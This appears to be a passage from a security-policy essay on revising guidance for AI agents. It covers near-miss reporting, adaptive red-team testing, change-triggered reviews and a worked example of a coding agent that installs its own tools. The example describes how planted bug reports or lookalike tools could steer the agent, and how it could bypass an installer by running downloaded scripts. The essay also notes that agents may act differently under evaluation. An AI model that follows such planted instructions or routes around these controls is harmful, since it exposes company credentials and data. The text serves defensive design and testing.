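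Aviation has a well-established system for reporting near-misses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI has no equivalent on that scale, but NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October document on uninstructed actions, recommends that organizations set criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. Without common criteria, what companies report will range from every blocked request to nothing.

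However, incident reports come only after an event, and only if someone notices it. Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Guidance writers need both, since a researcher may demonstrate an attack long before it causes a reportable incident.

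### Repeated testing

A one-time assessment goes out of date when the agent changes or attackers improve. The adaptive tests showed that the same model can look secure against one attacker and weak against a better one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend regular penetration tests and red-team exercises that target agents' behavior. NIST's proof, which extends the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel to AI, also supports continuous monitoring. A company still has to decide how often to test.

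If new weaknesses appear at random times and every test finds all of them, a weakness goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. That is six months with annual tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. Real tests miss some weaknesses, so the actual averages are longer.

Results from repeated tests are hard to compare. If an agent resists 95% of attacks in March and 85% in June, either the agent got worse or the attackers got better. A company can tell which by keeping part of the test fixed, to show whether the agent has changed, and letting skilled attackers design the rest, to show how the agent does against current methods. The Frontier Model Forum asked CAISI for help with this problem, requesting repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection and general advice on testing agents.

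CISA also stages simulated attacks on organizations and publishes lessons from them. Geller (2026) reports on two with very different outcomes in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*. Exercises like these need skilled people, so companies with few staff can rarely run them every quarter. The six agencies add that small differences in wording can change results, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

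### Reviews triggered by a change

Reviewing an agent on a fixed schedule is a poor way to detect when it has become more dangerous. The purchasing agent in the six-agency guide had broad access to finance systems because its owners evaluated its permissions only when they first deployed it. Over time, other agents began to rely on its outputs and trust its actions, which made it a better target even though its own permissions hadn't changed.

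The remedy is to review the agent whenever something important changes, such as its model, tools or permissions. The agencies recommend testing agents under such changes. In SP 800-53, the risk assessment control (RA-3) calls for updating the assessment when the system or its surroundings change significantly, and the controls on written policies call for a review after events that the organization defines. A company can therefore adopt agent-specific triggers without waiting for NIST. It can also define those triggers so narrowly that none ever occurs, which is a good reason for an overlay to name a minimum set of events.

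Reviewing every tool update can become unmanageable. An agent with 20 tools, each updated monthly, would need 240 reviews a year. A program could handle most of them by checking that the new version has a valid signature and needs no new access. A person would review only changes that add a source of untrusted text, a secret or a way to send data out, because those change the threat model.

Companies may also not see some changes. Anthropic warned NIST that the operator of a remote tool can alter it after approval. Each time the scaffolding loads the tool, it can compare a fingerprint of the tool's description with the approved one. This would reveal new instructions in the description, but not a change in what the tool does with the data it receives. To guard against that, the company can only limit what it sends to the tool.

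### Expiry dates

Guidance with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, whereas guidance that is only scheduled for review stays in force if nobody does the review. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, puts an expiry date on its working documents, called Internet-Drafts. They expire after six months unless their authors update or replace them. Finished security guidance seldom has an expiry date.

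Putting an expiry date on a safeguard would be risky. If a rule that keeps credentials away from public text lapsed because NIST was short of staff, companies would be less safe than if they had kept a somewhat dated rule. Expiry dates should go on things that lose their justification over time, such as permissions, exceptions and assumptions. For access, the six-agency guide recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete and delegations with an expiry time. If nobody renews an agent's permission, the agent stops working and someone notices, which is inconvenient but safe.

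Expiry dates could also work for numbers in guidance. A patching deadline might carry the note "based on attacker speeds observed in 2026; review by June 2027". If the review was late, the deadline would stay in force, and readers would know to treat it as a minimum. The main weakness is routine renewal. A manager with 50 expiring permissions will probably approve them all, unless renewal requires something specific, such as evidence that the agent used the permission in the past three months.

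### Outcomes shown by a test

A control lasts longer if it states what must be true and leaves the method open. For example, the control "Screen bug reports for malicious instructions" ties a company to filters, which adaptive attackers can beat. "Text from the public can't cause the deployment credential to leave the company" would still be a good requirement even if filters became useless or the company replaced its agent.

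Nelson and colleagues organize their incident guidance around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A separate online tool links the outcomes to controls in SP 800-53 that can help achieve them, so NIST can revise the links without changing the outcomes. FedRAMP similarly lets cloud providers sometimes address a flaw without repairing it completely, by preventing attackers from automating its exploitation or reaching it from the internet.

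Outcome controls are only as good as the tests for them. An assessor can definitively check some outcomes, such as whether the session that reads bug reports is kept from accessing the credential, by inspecting the permissions and trying to open the credential file from that session. No test can confirm that "the agent never follows a stranger's instructions", because a model that resists 300 attempts may still fail on the next. Authors can avoid much of this difficulty by stating outcomes for the whole system instead of the model.

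### A worked revision: the agent installs its own tools

Suppose the company has split the coding agent's work as described earlier. The session that reads public text can access the private source code but not the deployment credential, and an ordinary program publishes each fix after a person reviews it. The maintainers now want the reading session to install new tools by itself, because it keeps running into bugs that require a special debugger or file converter.

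A change to the agent's permissions triggers a review. The permissions are in a configuration file, and the deployment software won't start the agent if the file's fingerprint differs from the one in the last approved review. So the maintainers can't add a permission and forget the review.

In the threat model, the session has three untrusted sources, one secret and two outlets, which make six possible theft paths. A new tool can increase each of these numbers. Its description and results are text that someone else wrote, it may need its own access key, and its operator receives whatever the agent sends it.

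| Design | Sources × secrets × outlets | Theft paths |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 × 1 × 2 | 6 |
| One new tool connected to an outside service | 4 × 1 × 3 | 12 |
| The same tool with its own access key | 4 × 2 × 3 | 24 |
| Five connected tools without keys | 8 × 1 × 7 | 56 |
| Approved tools that run without network access | 3 × 1 × 2 | 6 |

A larger problem is that the agent could keep adding tools, so any count made today would become outdated. A stranger could also influence which tools it adds. Before, an attacker who filed a bug report could use only the outlets the company had provided. Now the attacker can use the report to recommend a "crash analyzer" they control, which becomes a new outlet if the agent adds it. The six agencies describe related dangers, including malicious tools with names that resemble legitimate ones, and warn that agents more often choose tools with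 persuasive descriptions.

The count covers only theft that works through the model. A malicious tool that runs on the company's machine can read files and send them out without giving the model any instructions, so the company also needs to restrict what the tool's code can do.

The maintainers have to change some of the values and rules they chose, but they don't need new controls. The periods below are examples.

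| Control | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software (CM-7(5)) | A fixed list, reviewed once a year | A list of exact versions; each entry lapses after 90 days unless a person renews it |
| Privilege review (AC-6(7)) | Once a year | Also before any change to the agent's model, tools or permissions |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | A person reviews each release | The agent may also request tools, but only a person can add one to the list |
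| Information flow (AC-4) | Web requests and issue comments only | No network access for new tools, unless a person approves a specific address |

The agent can now install anything on the list without asking. If it needs something else, it files a request. Tools that work without a network, such as most debuggers and file converters, leave the count at six, provided the reviewer was right to trust them. If one of them returns planted instructions, it adds a source and raises the count to eight (4 × 1 × 2), which is still far better than 56. A tool that needs an outside address gets a separate review and a new count.

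**The test.** Ordinary software enforces these rules, so most of the checks have a clear result. The testers try to install:

- a tool that isn't on the list;
- a listed tool with one altered line of code;
- a tool with a name one letter different from an approved one;
- a listed tool whose entry lapsed yesterday.

Every attempt should fail. Testers also run an approved tool that tries to contact an unapproved address, and check that the agent can't edit the list. Finally, skilled attackers spend several days writing bug reports, trying to get an unlisted tool running by any route.

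Attackers would probably find a way around the installer, because a coding agent can write and run programs without it. The agent could download a tool's source code from a web page, save it as a script and run it, either because a stranger suggested this or because it was trying to finish its task. Blocking every unapproved program would also block the test scripts the agent writes and needs for its work. It would be better to apply the network rule to the whole session, so that any code the agent runs has to use the same monitored gateway. A downloaded script would then have no network access that the agent didn't already have.

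The testers repeat the failed case after the correction. They also practice rolling back by removing every new tool and restoring the previous configuration, since the agencies recommend having a way to return an agent to a known good state. The company then records the new fingerprint, which will change again if it later replaces the model. The number of paths will stay the same, but a more capable model may find routes that the old one missed, so the testers need to repeat only the attackers' part of the test in full.

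### Compliance burden and auditors

Frequent revisions can take time that security staff need for securing systems. Providers that had planned for FedRAMP's original June 2027 deadline learned in mid-June 2026 that they had less than six months. If they miss the new deadline, they can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective plan, and then they lose it. A small provider could easily neglect other work to meet that schedule.

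But a good revision also removes work, because guidance that only grows will eventually be too long to follow. CISA's directive replaced two older ones and lets agencies defer action on lower-risk flaws, whereas the previous rules treated every known exploited flaw as about equally urgent. A revision of agent guidance could do the same, for instance by adding a rule about credentials and dropping the marking of outside text from the list of required defenses.

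Auditors need to apply the same criteria to every company, and companies need to know those criteria in advance. The tests can still change every quarter if the criteria stay fixed and only the attacks vary. For example, "No unlisted tool gains network access" can remain a criterion for years while testers try current attacks. The auditor would record the version of the guidance, the date, and the skill and time available to the attackers, so that readers can interpret the result.

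Testing against current attackers is still less fair than a conventional audit, because a company tested in December faces better attackers than one tested in March. It therefore makes sense to base the pass mark on checks with definite answers and report the attackers' success rate separately. An auditor can also confirm that the review process works by choosing a few changes to the agent and asking to see the review of each.

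### Secrecy and vendor influence

Guidance can't improve from incidents that nobody hears about. Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream* describes a 2026 conference talk by Adam Shostack, who popularized the four questions of threat modeling, and Adrian Sanabria. They argued that every industry concerned with safety has a process for publishing the details of its failures, but cybersecurity still lacks one.

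Companies are understandably reluctant to report incidents, because a report can invite lawsuits and the exact text of a successful injection may work on another company's agent. But people who revise guidance rarely need the exact text or the victim's name. For the coding agent, they would need to know only that a public bug report led to a tool being installed, that the tool had network access, and that the approved list covered only the installer. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, proposes tying reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. Improving guidance is one such purpose, and a confidential reporting system like aviation's would suit it better than a public register of victims.

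Nobody can write good guidance without vendors, because they know how agents work and see most of the incidents. But vendors also tend to recommend what they sell. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the head of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management, responds to CISA's alert by recommending identity as "the primary perimeter". The advice may be right, but the company was unlikely to recommend anything else.

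Faster revision could give large vendors more influence over guidance, because they can assign staff to every draft, while a university group or a hospital may not hear about a two-week comment period until it is over. Controls that specify outcomes offer some protection, since a company can meet them with any product or with none. Authors can also ask anyone who proposes a safeguard to have it tested by attackers who don't work for them.

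### Small organizations

Most of these mechanisms rely on security staff. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, whom Zurier interviewed, describes someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and must work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. That person can't build an attack tree or convert a security plan to OSCAL. Another interviewee, John Strand, points out that even a good warning can be a burden, because an organization that receives one may later have to answer for how it responded.

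Small organizations need a short checklist that somebody else keeps current. The supplier of a coding agent could do much of this through default settings, by shipping the agent with tool installation switched off, credentials that expire after each job, and a maintained list of approved tools. Software updates would then revise the settings without customers having to read any guidance. Customers would have to trust the supplier to choose safety over convenience, so an outside body should publish minimum settings and test whether products meet them.

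The list itself should include the triggers. A utility that rents one agent to answer customers' emails could follow an instruction such as "if the agent gets access to a new system, switch it off until your supplier has checked it". Thomas and another interviewee also want the federal government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. That would cost far more than publishing a list, but someone has to be available at all hours to carry out a preapproved containment measure.
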